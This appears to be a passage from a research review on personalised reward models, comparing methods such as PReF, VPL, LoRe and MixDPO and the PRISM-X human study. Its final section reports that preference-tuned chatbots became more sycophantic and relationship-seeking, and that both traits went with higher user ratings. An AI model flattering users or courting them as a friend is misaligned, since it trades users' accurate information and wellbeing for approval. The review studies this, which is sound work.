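| | s | q | Gain if the type is known | Type identified after four choices | Gain after four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
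| Synthetic set | 0.3 | 0.98 | 34 points | 99% | 33 points |
| Real people | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 points | 65% | 1.5 points |

In the synthetic set, four choices are almost as good as perfect knowledge. For real people, four choices give a gain of only 1.5 points, close to the gains of about one point on new PRISM users.

The inputs are informed guesses. The high q is based on PERSONA's 96% agreement, and 0.75 is in the middle of the range that the human retest suggests. The formula can also be compared with the results of Dong and colleagues, who tested one method, user embeddings, on both simulated and real users. In P-SOUPS, six simulated users with opposed tastes are closely divided on 98% of pairs. With perfectly reliable choices, the formula allows a gain of up to 49 points, and the actual gain was 37. The real TL;DR annotators are closely divided on 27% of pairs. With q = 0.75, the limit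 is 7 points, and the actual gain was 4.

Only 16% of PersonalLLM's pairs are closely divided, so the formula limits the gain to 8 points, but the actual gain was 14. The formula is based on two equal groups, while PersonalLLM's eight users mostly split seven to one or six to two. A personalised model also gains on those lopsided pairs by predicting the one or two dissenters correctly. The formula explains why gains differ so much between datasets, but it is too crude to predict any one result.

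### PReF with and without real labels

PReF comes closest to a direct comparison of simulated and real labels, because researchers have tried it with both on PRISM's prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues report their results under the name PRISM, but they say that a role-playing model produced the labels because the original data lacked overlap.

The prompts and participant profiles were real. Shenfeld and colleagues kept 2,262 controversial prompts, each with one original answer, and had Qwen 2.5 7B rewrite the answer to suit a randomly chosen participant. The role-playing model then judged each pair of answers in the role of each of 50 participants, using profiles that included their written instructions for an ideal AI and their ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality. Rezk and colleagues examined the released data and found exactly 50 users for every training pair and about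 75 judgements per user. They also found that the code uses GPT-4o-mini, although Shenfeld and colleagues reported using GPT-4o.

(Rezk and colleagues describe this as an evaluation on PERSONA instead of PRISM. More exactly, it applies PERSONA's procedure to descriptions of PRISM's participants.)

On the simulated labels, PReF led the pooled model by 10 to 15 points of AUC when it had fewer than ten answers from a new user. AUC measures how well a model's scores separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and 50% is chance. After ten answers from the user, a policy steered with PReF won 80.2% of comparisons with unpersonalised answers, according to a language-model judge. A policy prompted with the participants' own written instructions won 61.9%. PReF's win rate was about ten points above the pooled model's, so steering with the pooled model must have won roughly 70%. More than half of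 PReF's advantage over the unpersonalised answers therefore came from the simulated users' shared preferences.

Rezk and colleagues used people's actual choices, which gave them about 27,000 training pairs instead of 90,000. With this data, PReF's accuracy was 1.8 points below the pooled model's on the full test set.

The labels may not explain the whole reversal. The real data also lack the overlap that PReF's SVD depends on. Rezk and colleagues changed the SVD step as well, because they needed scores for single answers and the original procedure starts from pairs. The two studies also used different metrics, AUC in one and accuracy in the other. A clean test would keep PReF and the pairs the same and replace the simulated judgements with human ones. No one seems to have done this, though Community Alignment's shared prompts would allow something similar.

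Even the ranking of methods changes between synthetic and real data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared three personalised methods on the synthetic Attributes dataset, and Rezk and colleagues later tested the same three on real choices.

| Method | Attributes, 20 answers per new user | PRISM, real choices | TL;DR, real choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 85% | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 80% | 60.3% | 68.7% |
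| PAL | 61% | 62.5% | 87.0% |
| Pooled | Not in this comparison | 64.5% | 73.7% |

(Shenfeld and colleagues label the Attributes figures as win rates in one place and as AUC in another. The other columns show accuracy.)

The order on Attributes is exactly reversed on TL;DR, where PAL goes from last to first. Who ran the tests may explain some of this, since PReF's developers tuned the competing methods on Attributes. PReF's TL;DR score is also an average over runs that varied by about eight points. Still, the method with the highest score on Attributes would have been a poor choice for the TL;DR annotators.

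### Preferences that stereotypes can't reveal

A language model playing a persona may well infer the persona's tastes from stereotypes. If a profile describes an enthusiastic user, the model will probably choose enthusiastic answers. A policy built on a similar language model can apply the same stereotype and so appear to have learned something about the user.

Spohn and colleagues designed a benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), to rule this out. It has ten user attributes, such as enthusiastic or anxious, which show only in how users phrase their prompts, and ten answer properties, such as persuasive or casual. The researchers randomly generate a hidden table, C, that links the attributes to the properties. In one run enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers, and in the next they might dislike casual ones. A policy has to learn the links from the scores that simulated users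 give during training, because they can't be inferred from general knowledge, and then recognise the attribute in a new user's prompts.

The score of an answer y for user u is

reward = Σ_j Σ_i C_ji a_i J_j(y)

where a_i is 1 if the user has attribute i, −1 if they have its opposite and 0 otherwise, and J_j(y) is the judge's rating of how far y has property j. Each entry of C is as likely to be positive as negative. If an answer doesn't depend on the user, every term therefore averages to zero over many random tables, whatever biases the judge has. A policy that only looks personalised gains nothing. Spohn and colleagues confirmed this with the model that pretended to know the user. On a score with random signs built in the same way, it came out slightly below the ordinary version.

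The benchmark hasn't been used on pluralistic reward models. Spohn and colleagues tested three other ways to personalise a policy: retrieving examples or summaries from similar users, placing a learned vector before the prompt, and "routing", in which a classifier predicts the user's preferred style and adds an instruction to the prompt. Each new user supplied two prompts.

Routing did best, winning 64% of the non-tied comparisons against the unpersonalised policy with Qwen 3.5 27B and 58% with Llama 3.1 8B. Retrieval won about 54% with Qwen and made no difference with Llama. The learned vector, tested only on Llama, also made no difference. Even when routing was given the user's true preference, it won only 74% with Qwen, partly because many prompts leave little room for style.

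These gains are modest compared with those on Attributes, but APM is harder in several ways. Its policies see two prompts from a new user and none of that user's choices. When Spohn and colleagues gave routing four prompts, its wins per loss rose to 2.21. When they cut the benchmark from ten attributes and ten properties to two of each, wins per loss rose to 4.61, or 82% of decided comparisons. The number of types a designer includes can therefore change the result more than the method does. Spohn and colleagues didn't run a matched version with stereotypical preferences, so their results don't show how much stereotypes inflate other benchmarks. APM may also be too strict. If verbose people really do like verbose answers, a policy that uses this serves them well, but APM doesn't reward it.

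Personalising the style also lowered benchmark scores. With routing, Qwen lost 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning), 10.5 points on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and 14.1 points on the age questions in BBQ (a test of social bias). The last two losses are hard to reconcile with Spohn and colleagues' description of such losses as generally small. The version that knew the user's true preference still lost 8.2 points on BBQ, so much of the loss seems to come from the style instruction rather than from wrong guesses about the user.

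### What synthetic sets are good for

Researchers often choose synthetic data for the same features that inflate gains. They can set the amount of disagreement, the number of preference types and the number of labels, then change one while holding the others fixed. Spohn and colleagues used this control to show that more types make the task harder. No dataset of real people allows this, because researchers can't choose how many preference types a real population has.

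Synthetic users can also all judge the same pairs, which real users don't do in most preference datasets. Synthetic labels are cheap too. PERSONA contains more pairs than Community Alignment has comparisons, but it needed only 80 people for its human check, while Community Alignment used 3,603 paid annotators.

Perhaps the best argument for synthetic personas is that researchers know which traits the personas were given. Shenfeld and colleagues examined what PReF's base functions had learned from Attributes and found several of these traits, including informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate. With real people, researchers have no list of true traits to check against, so they can't tell whether a model has found a real dimension of taste or a quirk of the data.

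Synthetic sets are useful for finding faults, because a method that can't learn simple, consistent, strongly opposed tastes from a hundred labels is unlikely to cope with real ones. Success on them is much weaker evidence that a method will work for real people, although it can carry over. The reward functions PReF learned from Attributes were later used in a small trial with volunteers, and FSPO, a method trained on synthetic preferences, has also been tested with people.

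Invented preferences can also be based on real ones. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from a values survey with nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's stated values and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

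Agarwal and colleagues tested how much of the survey's information the synthetic pairs preserved by trying to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. A simple classifier was right 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% using the synthetic pairs, compared with 20% by chance, so the conversion kept most of the information. Differences between people within each country also stayed about as large as in the survey. These pairs have better support than a role-playing model's guesses about a profile, because real people stated the values behind them. But someone who tells an interviewer that obedience matters in children may still prefer a chatbot answer that recommends independence.

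## Whether a more accurate reward model gives better output

Among ordinary reward models, the more accurate ones are usually better at picking the best of several finished drafts. Accuracy is a much weaker predictor of how well a reward model steers a policy token by token or trains one with PPO. There is less evidence on personalised reward models, and in the most direct test there was no link between their accuracy and the quality of the generated text.

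### Policy accuracy

In that test, Rezk and colleagues checked whether each reward model ranks finished answers correctly, whether a policy guided by it also does so, and whether that policy then writes better. For the second check they introduced a measure called policy accuracy. It is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the user's preferred answer gets the higher score from the formula that guides the writing. In reward-guided decoding, that formula adds up the policy's own score and the weighted reward for the text so far, over every token t of an answer:

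s(x, y) = Σ_t [ln π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) + w × r_i(x, y_1 … y_t)]

Ordinary held-out accuracy uses only the reward for the finished answer. Policy accuracy also depends on the rewards for all the partial answers and on what the policy already tends to write, so a reward model can score well on one and badly on the other.

On TL;DR, LoRe had 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. The small separate network for each annotator had 77% reward accuracy but 50% to 55% policy accuracy, depending on the size of the policy, and the pooled model had 74% and about 60%. Only LoRe beat the same policies with no reward model, which ranked 62% to 65% of pairs correctly. This comparison is slightly uneven because the formula for unguided policies averages over tokens instead of summing over them, so an answer's length affects the two scores differently. PAL had the highest reward accuracy on this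 data, but it has no policy accuracy because it doesn't support reward-guided decoding.

Rezk and colleagues compare how reward accuracy and policy accuracy rank the methods using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. At τ = 0.08, the method with the higher reward accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in 54% of pairs of methods, and at τ = 0.31 in about 65%.

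These correlations come from only eight methods per dataset, so τ has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the low values don't rule out a moderate relationship. On PRISM, VPL had the highest policy accuracy by only one or two points with the two smaller policies, and it trailed slightly with the two larger ones. The margin of error is about eight points because there are only 139 test pairs. These results are weak evidence for the complete inversion that Rezk and colleagues describe, in which VPL had the highest policy accuracy although its reward accuracy was almost ten points below the pooled model's.

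### Predicting researchers' own titles

Policy accuracy is still measured on answers that somebody else has already written. To test what the policy itself writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of research abstracts and the titles their authors gave them. The policy writes a title for each abstract, and the researchers compare it with the real one. The dataset has 485 authors for training and 126 new authors for testing, with about 49 preference pairs each.

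The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts the words two texts share. Suppose the real title has ten words, the generated one has eight, and four words appear in both. Half the generated words are in the real title, and they cover 40% of it, which gives a ROUGE-1 of about 44.

With the largest policy, at 7 billion parameters, the pooled model and LoRe both reached 46.0, although their reward accuracies on Pref-LaMP were 85% and 66%. A simpler method did better, reaching 48.9 by adding to the prompt a few of the author's past preference pairs that were most relevant to the new abstract.

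| Policy size | Unguided | Guided by pooled model | Guided by LoRe | Author's examples, chosen at random | Author's examples, chosen for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe have the same score, to one decimal place, at every policy size. Their guided titles were probably very similar, so the small gain over unguided titles probably didn't come from knowledge of the individual author. Prompting didn't help the two smallest policies much, but its advantage grew with policy size, presumably because larger models are better at learning from examples. For titles as long as the example above, its 2.9-point lead at 7B amounts to one more matching word in about every four titles.

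Across all the methods, reward accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1 at every policy size (τ between −0.11 and −0.15), and policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1 no better. One version of the pooled model, which averages its rewards over all the tokens, had the highest policy accuracy of any reward model with the 7B policy, at 78%. But the titles generated with its guidance scored only 38.9 on ROUGE-1, well below those generated without guidance.

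The design of the pairs may explain much of this. In each pair, the preferred title is the real one and the rejected title belongs to a different paper on a similar subject. A reward model can therefore do well by matching titles to abstracts, without capturing the author's taste, and this is presumably how the pooled model reached 85%. But a 7B policy rarely writes a title for the wrong paper, so a reward model that is good at rejecting such titles has little to correct. The result shows that accuracy on a set of pairs can be irrelevant to the writing, but it doesn't show that accuracy in judging an author's style would be irrelevant too.

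Word overlap is also a crude measure of preference. A researcher might prefer a generated title to the published one, yet it would still get a lower ROUGE-1 score for using different words. ROUGE-1 may particularly favour prompting with relevant examples from an author's earlier work, because authors reuse technical terms and those examples contain many of them. A comparison with relevant examples from other authors would show how much of the gain comes from personalisation, but Rezk and colleagues don't report one.

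Their reward models were also small, with half a billion parameters or fewer, and they tested only one way of steering. Best-of-N or longer texts, such as advice or conversation, might have given a different result. PRISM-X, the subject of the next section, compares prompting to training on people's own preferences, with the participants as judges.

### When the reward model judges its own work

The same experiment shows why researchers shouldn't evaluate outputs with the reward model that steered them. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with the unguided ones. The pooled model scored its guided titles higher 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was only half a point better.

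| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Prefers its own guided title (7B) | Change in ROUGE-1 from unguided (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 85% | 99.9% | +0.5 |
| Pooled, averaged over tokens | 85% | 84.4% | −6.6 |
| GenARM | 84% | 99.8% | −0.3 |
| LoRe | 66% | 73.7% | +0.5 |
| PReF | 51% | 55.5% | +0.4 |
| VPL | 44% | 48.4% | −7.9 |

(VPL's ROUGE-1 varied by about 14 points between runs.)

The test is circular, like Khanov and colleagues' use of average reward, but the figures are useful for diagnosis. VPL gave its own guided titles the higher score only about half the time, so the steering failed to raise even the score it was meant to raise. That problem calls for a better decoding method. With the pooled model and GenARM, steering almost always raised the score but hardly changed the quality of the titles, which calls for a better reward model.

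### Why a good ranker can be a poor guide

One reason is that reward-guided decoding relies on scores for partial answers. Whether "I'm sorry to hear that" is a good start depends on what follows, and a reward model trained only on complete answers has not learned to score openings.

This can't be the whole explanation, because GenARM is a pooled reward model designed to score each next token, and it still failed to improve the titles at 7B. Rezk and colleagues suggest two further reasons, which they describe as preliminary. First, the policy's probabilities and the reward can favor different tokens, and which has more influence may change from token to token. Second, mistakes can accumulate. A few badly scored tokens make little difference to the total when a model ranks two finished answers, but when it writes, one badly chosen token affects everything after it. If guidance causes a serious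 mistake at one token in a hundred, a ten-token title has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a 100-token answer has a 63% chance.

The size of a reward model's scores also matters, but accuracy ignores it. Score size may explain why a variant of LoRe produced much worse titles than the pooled model (41.1 against 46.0) with the same 85% accuracy, although the variant's results varied greatly between runs.

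Best-of-N avoids the problem of fragments, since the reward model scores only complete drafts. A simple model shows how much accuracy should matter there. Suppose a person's liking for a policy's drafts follows a normal distribution, and so do the reward model's errors. If the model ranks a share a of random pairs of drafts correctly, its scores have a correlation with the person's liking of

ρ = sin(π(a − 0.5))

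where π is the number 3.14…, not the policy. The best of 16 random drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the draft that the reward model picks is on average 1.77ρ better. At 50% accuracy the gain is zero. It is 0.75 standard deviations at 64% accuracy, 1.25 at 75% and 1.57 at 85%.

Under these assumptions, greater accuracy therefore gives better output, but small improvements give small gains. Going from 64% to 65% accuracy would add 0.05 standard deviations. *One Adapts to Any* reports a lead of about one percentage point over the pooled model on new PRISM users. The formula also uses accuracy on the policy's own drafts, which may be much more alike than the answers in a benchmark.

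### What happens with ordinary reward models

The evidence on pooled reward models is much stronger, because researchers have tested far more of them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other general skills. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

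They then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 drafts on seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen drafts was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This supports using accuracy as a guide for best-of-N, at least where answers are mostly right or wrong.

The correlation is less reassuring for choosing between personalised models. The 113 reward models ranged from very good to very bad, apparently including some deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and a wide range makes a correlation stronger. Personalised and pooled models on PRISM usually differ by only a few points. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak policy to write the answers. Stronger policies got so many of their 16 answers right that it mattered less which answer was chosen.

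The pattern was different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same family as the policy, with similar training prompts | 50–69% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same family, with low benchmark scores | 6–41% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
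| Two from the same family, with different training prompts | 66–67% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70–73% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very poor reward model ruined the policy, but above a score of about 50%, more accuracy made no visible difference. In the first row, the policy trained with the least accurate reward model scored 60.2, and the one trained with the most accurate scored 59.8. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, yet their PPO policies barely improved on the starting point. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for PPO, and that a reward model works best when it comes from the same family as the policy.

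They also cite Razin and others, who found that PPO's success depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers. If all the answers get nearly the same score, PPO has little signal to learn from, even when the scores rank them correctly. This could matter for personalised reward models, since a policy's answers often differ little in the qualities on which people disagree.

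If personalised reward models behave the same way, a one-to-five-point gain in accuracy could easily disappear during PPO. However, the tests here measure general competence, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on how well a policy suits individual tastes.

### Personalized RewardBench and its claim to predict output

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim that their benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, predicts the quality of personalised output. They published it in April as a rival to the similarly named PersonalRewardBench of Ryan and colleagues. Personalized RewardBench contains 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question has a rubric listing about five things that the user wanted the answer to cover.

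Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question. It received the rubric and followed it when writing the preferred answer, and was told to avoid meeting the rubric's criteria when writing the rejected one. Human annotators used a five-point scale to rate how well the answers satisfied the rubric, and gave the preferred answers about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any reward model in any subject area, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions. When it also saw the rubric, it scored 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues interpret the gap as the part of people's preferences that general models can't infer. But 75.94% is surprisingly high for a model that had no information about the user. They attribute this to an overlap between what individuals want and what makes an answer good for anyone.

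Another possible explanation is that a reward model can get many pairs right by recognising general quality. Ma and colleagues describe the two answers in each pair as equally good except for how well they suit the user, but annotators rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness in all three areas. For the society questions, average helpfulness was 4.97 for preferred answers and 4.30 for rejected ones. Simple classifiers that used only features of style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, also reached 61% to 65% accuracy.

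To test whether the benchmark predicts output quality, Ma and colleagues used six reward models with a small policy, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, under both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the outputs against each user's rubric.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
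| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

(The policy alone scored 0.136.)

The least accurate reward model gave the second-best output with both methods. Spearman's ρ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for PersonalRewardBench. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

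Six reward models are far too few for that conclusion, though the benchmark may well be useful. With six, ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. A random ranking would give a ρ of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Removing just one model, InternLM2 1.8B, raises the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, which still aren't significant with only five models.

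Ma and colleagues respond to the concern about sample size by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject area, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The individual accuracies are therefore fairly precise, although several of the intervals overlap. But measuring each model precisely doesn't make up for the small number of models in the correlation, which is still based on only six.

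They also report an NDCG of 0.92 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This measure gives most of its weight to the top of the list. Under their formula, any ranking of six models that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90, however it orders the other five. A random ranking would put the right model first one time in six.

The comparison with PersonalRewardBench also favors the new benchmark, because the test of output uses the new benchmark's questions and rubrics. A reward model that suits those questions will do well on both. PersonalRewardBench has different prompts and takes its preferences from people's actual choices. Ma and colleagues show that the Qwen judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the new benchmark's pairs, but each pair contains one answer that follows the rubric and one written to avoid it, and ordinary drafts from one policy are much harder to tell apart.

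The PPO results also come from unusual conditions. Ma and colleagues removed the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained one. None of the reward models came from the same family as the policy, a mismatch that caused poor PPO results in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

Most importantly, none of the six is a pluralistic reward model. Ma and colleagues tested the accuracy of personalised methods such as VPL and GPO, after adapting them to work without a user's past choices, but didn't use them to produce any output.

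More encouragingly, *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) reports that training a personalised reward model to generate a checklist for judging answers improved both reward accuracy and personalised generation. Some methods can do well on both even if the correlation across methods is weak.

### Training a policy on preferences of different strengths

DPO avoids the step from score to text altogether. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, adapt DPO to a population in which some people's preferences are stronger than others'. In ordinary DPO, a fixed number β, usually 0.1, sets how decisively people are assumed to choose. MixDPO instead treats β as a random quantity and learns its distribution during training. For a pair in which someone preferred A to B, the loss is

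−ln E[σ(βd)], with d = ln[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − ln[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

where E is the average over possible values of β. Suppose the policy strongly favours the wrong answer, with d = −30. With β fixed at 0.1, the loss is 3.05. If β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the average is still 0.1 but the loss is only 1.72, because the formula allows for the possibility that this was a weak preference. A few surprising choices then have less influence on the policy.

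Since β is always positive, the method can't represent people who want opposite things. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. In the 60/40 example, it would still give everyone the same policy and couldn't identify who preferred B.

On PRISM, GPT-4 Turbo compared each tuned policy with the same model before preference training. With Pythia 2.8B as the base model, ordinary DPO won 51.1% of comparisons and the best version of MixDPO won 62.3%, a gain of 11.2 points. With Llama 3.2 1B, the gain was about three points.

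The larger figure is not very stable. In a fuller set of results for the same models and data, DPO had a win rate of 58.7% and the same version of MixDPO had 64.0%, which roughly halves the gain. That version also did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers, where its win rate with Pythia was 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for DPO. Another version, with a different family of distributions for β, did slightly better than DPO on Anthropic HH in the main results.

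It is also unclear how much the policy gained from learning how preferences vary. Imai and colleagues also tested versions that kept the distribution of β fixed at its starting values. On PRISM with Pythia, the fixed version had a higher win rate than most of the learned versions for one family of distributions, but a much lower win rate for the other.

The reported improvements extend to groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. These results measure how much more probable the policy makes the answers people in each group preferred, relative to the ones they rejected. They don't involve any newly generated text. GPT-4 Turbo did compare new text, but not on behalf of any PRISM participant, and no people rated the policies' answers.

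## The PRISM-X experiment: people judge models trained on their own preferences

In PRISM-X, the people whose preferences trained the policies also judged them. In September 2025, about 22 months after the original study, 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants came back. They were born in 52 countries, and each talked to four policies without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues found that people clearly preferred policies tuned on PRISM data to the alternatives, but that personalising the tuning made very little difference.

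### Four policies and four subjects

Participants compared:

- an untuned policy, which was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its maker released it
- a pooled policy, which was the same model tuned with ordinary DPO on everyone's preferences
- a personalised policy, tuned on the same preferences with P-DPO, the method of Li and colleagues that learns an embedding for each person
- a prompted policy, which was an untuned Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

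Each participant got one of four versions of the prompted policy, which combined two model sizes (8 billion or 70 billion parameters) with two descriptions of the participant. One description gave only demographic details, such as age and employment, and the other added the participant's own instructions for an ideal AI and the profile written by GPT-4o. All the policies were instructed to answer in about 50 words, the same limit as in the original study.

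Each participant completed four rounds in random order. Three rounds repeated PRISM's subjects: anything, values and controversy. The fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which was not one of PRISM's subjects, so it tests whether the benefits of tuning extend to a new subject.

In each round, participants wrote one prompt, saw the four policies' answers side by side, and picked their favourite and the one that felt most personalised. The choice of favourite is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because all four policies answered the same message. Participants then kept talking to all four policies for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The policies' labels and positions changed from round to round.

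Finally, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each policy, up to $10. The question used a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which is designed to make honesty the best strategy. A person whose bid is at least as high as a hidden price buys at that price, and otherwise there is no sale. If the hidden price is $3, someone who bids $8 pays $3. The bid decides whether people buy but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding more or less than the subscription is worth to them. No subscriptions were really on offer, so the bids are weaker evidence than purchases would be.

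### Most of the gain came from pooled tuning

| Measure | Personalised | Pooled | Untuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Top rankings for each one the untuned policy got | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating, compared with untuned | +5.78 | +4.33 | – | −3.61 |
| How engaging, compared with untuned | +7.69 | +5.93 | – | −4.50 |
| How personalised it felt, compared with untuned | +6.99 | +5.54 | – | −3.88 |
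| Weekly payment, compared with untuned | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |

The comparison between the personalised and pooled policies matters most. Pooled tuning raised the average rating by 4.33 points over the untuned policy, and personalised tuning added another 1.46, so three quarters of the total gain came from tuning on PRISM participants' preferences in general. Pooled tuning also accounted for a similar share of the increase in willingness to pay, 33 of the 43 cents.

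The 1.46-point difference is statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points, but small. Ratings were higher by more than twice that amount when the conversation was about emotional wellbeing instead of a subject the participant chose. The gap in first choices, 31.8% against 28.5%, falls just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

The final rankings show no significant difference between the personalised and pooled policies. According to a statistical model of the full rankings, people would prefer the personalised policy to the pooled one 51% of the time, with a margin of about two percentage points. The experiment was large enough to rule out a substantial advantage in the rankings. The personalised policy would beat the untuned one 59% of the time and the prompted one 65% of the time.

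Even the 1.46-point gap between the two tuned policies may be too high. In about 6.7% of conversations, a policy failed to produce an answer at least once, usually because no processor was available, and this happened most often to the pooled policy. An error message in place of the first answer lowered a policy's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjust for these errors in their main analysis. When they remove the affected data instead, the gap shrinks to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 points, depending on how much they remove, and all three figures are smaller than the likely margin of error. Both tuned policies still score higher than the untuned one in all of these analyses.

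Participants could not easily tell real personalisation from an answer they liked. In 79.4% of rounds, they chose the same first answer as their favourite and as the most personalised. They thought the pooled policy, which was given no information about them, was more personalised than the prompted policy, which was given a description of them. A user's impression that a chatbot's answers are personalised is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has captured their tastes.

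### How much of the preference was for longer answers

The tuned policies wrote longer answers than the others despite having the same word limit. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned policy and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of becoming the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the pooled policy's 49 extra characters would raise its odds against the untuned policy by about 25%, compared with its actual advantage of 31%.

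Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis with answer length as an extra variable to separate length from other qualities. All figures below are comparisons with the untuned policy.

| Measure | Personalised | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of first choice, before adjustment | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Odds of first choice, after adjustment | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Odds of top ranking, before adjustment | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
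| Odds of top ranking, after adjustment | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating, before adjustment | +5.78 | +4.33 | −3.61 |
| Rating, after adjustment | +3.26 | +2.54 | −1.96 |

Both tuned policies keep just over half of their lead in the ratings and a smaller share of their lead in the rankings. In first choices, the pooled policy's lead and the prompted policy's deficit both almost disappear.

The pooled policy isn't personalised, yet it also keeps a lead over the untuned one. The personalised policy's remaining lead therefore doesn't justify Kirk and colleagues' inference that personalisation offers something beyond longer text. Between the two tuned policies, the rankings are now tied and the gap in ratings has halved to 0.7 points. The personalised policy keeps its full lead over the pooled one only in first choices, because their first answers were about equally long.

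The adjusted ratings and rankings may also understate the value of tuning. They adjust for the length of the whole conversation, but people may keep talking to a policy because they like it, so a long conversation can be a result of the preference as well as a cause. The adjustment may also remove a real benefit of length, because when answers are limited to about 50 words, ten more words may contain something useful. Writing longer answers might help much less in a chatbot that already writes several paragraphs.

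### Sycophancy and relationship-seeking

Tuning also changed how the models answered. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming to have shared the user's experiences), specificity (giving concrete details suited to the question), and opinionatedness (willingness to take a position).

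The table shows how much higher the tuned policies scored on each trait than the other two, and how many rating points went with each extra point of that trait when length and the other traits stayed the same. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the tuned policies' lead in ratings.

| Trait | Difference in tuned policies | Rating points per point of the trait | Estimated contribution |
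|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 points |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 points |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect | None |

By this estimate, specific answers helped most, but sycophancy and relationship-seeking together accounted for nearly half of the four traits' combined contribution. These figures are correlations. Nobody varied the traits experimentally, so something else that goes with sycophancy could explain part of its apparent effect. The personalised policy had the highest average on all three rewarded traits, although its scores of 3.1 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking are in the lower half of the scale.

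Sycophancy also built up slightly within conversations with the tuned policies. When a participant became more agreeable or flattering, the policy's reply tended to be more sycophantic, and a sycophantic reply made the participant's next message more agreeable or flattering. Both effects were small, and participants showed no sycophancy in about 90% of conversations.

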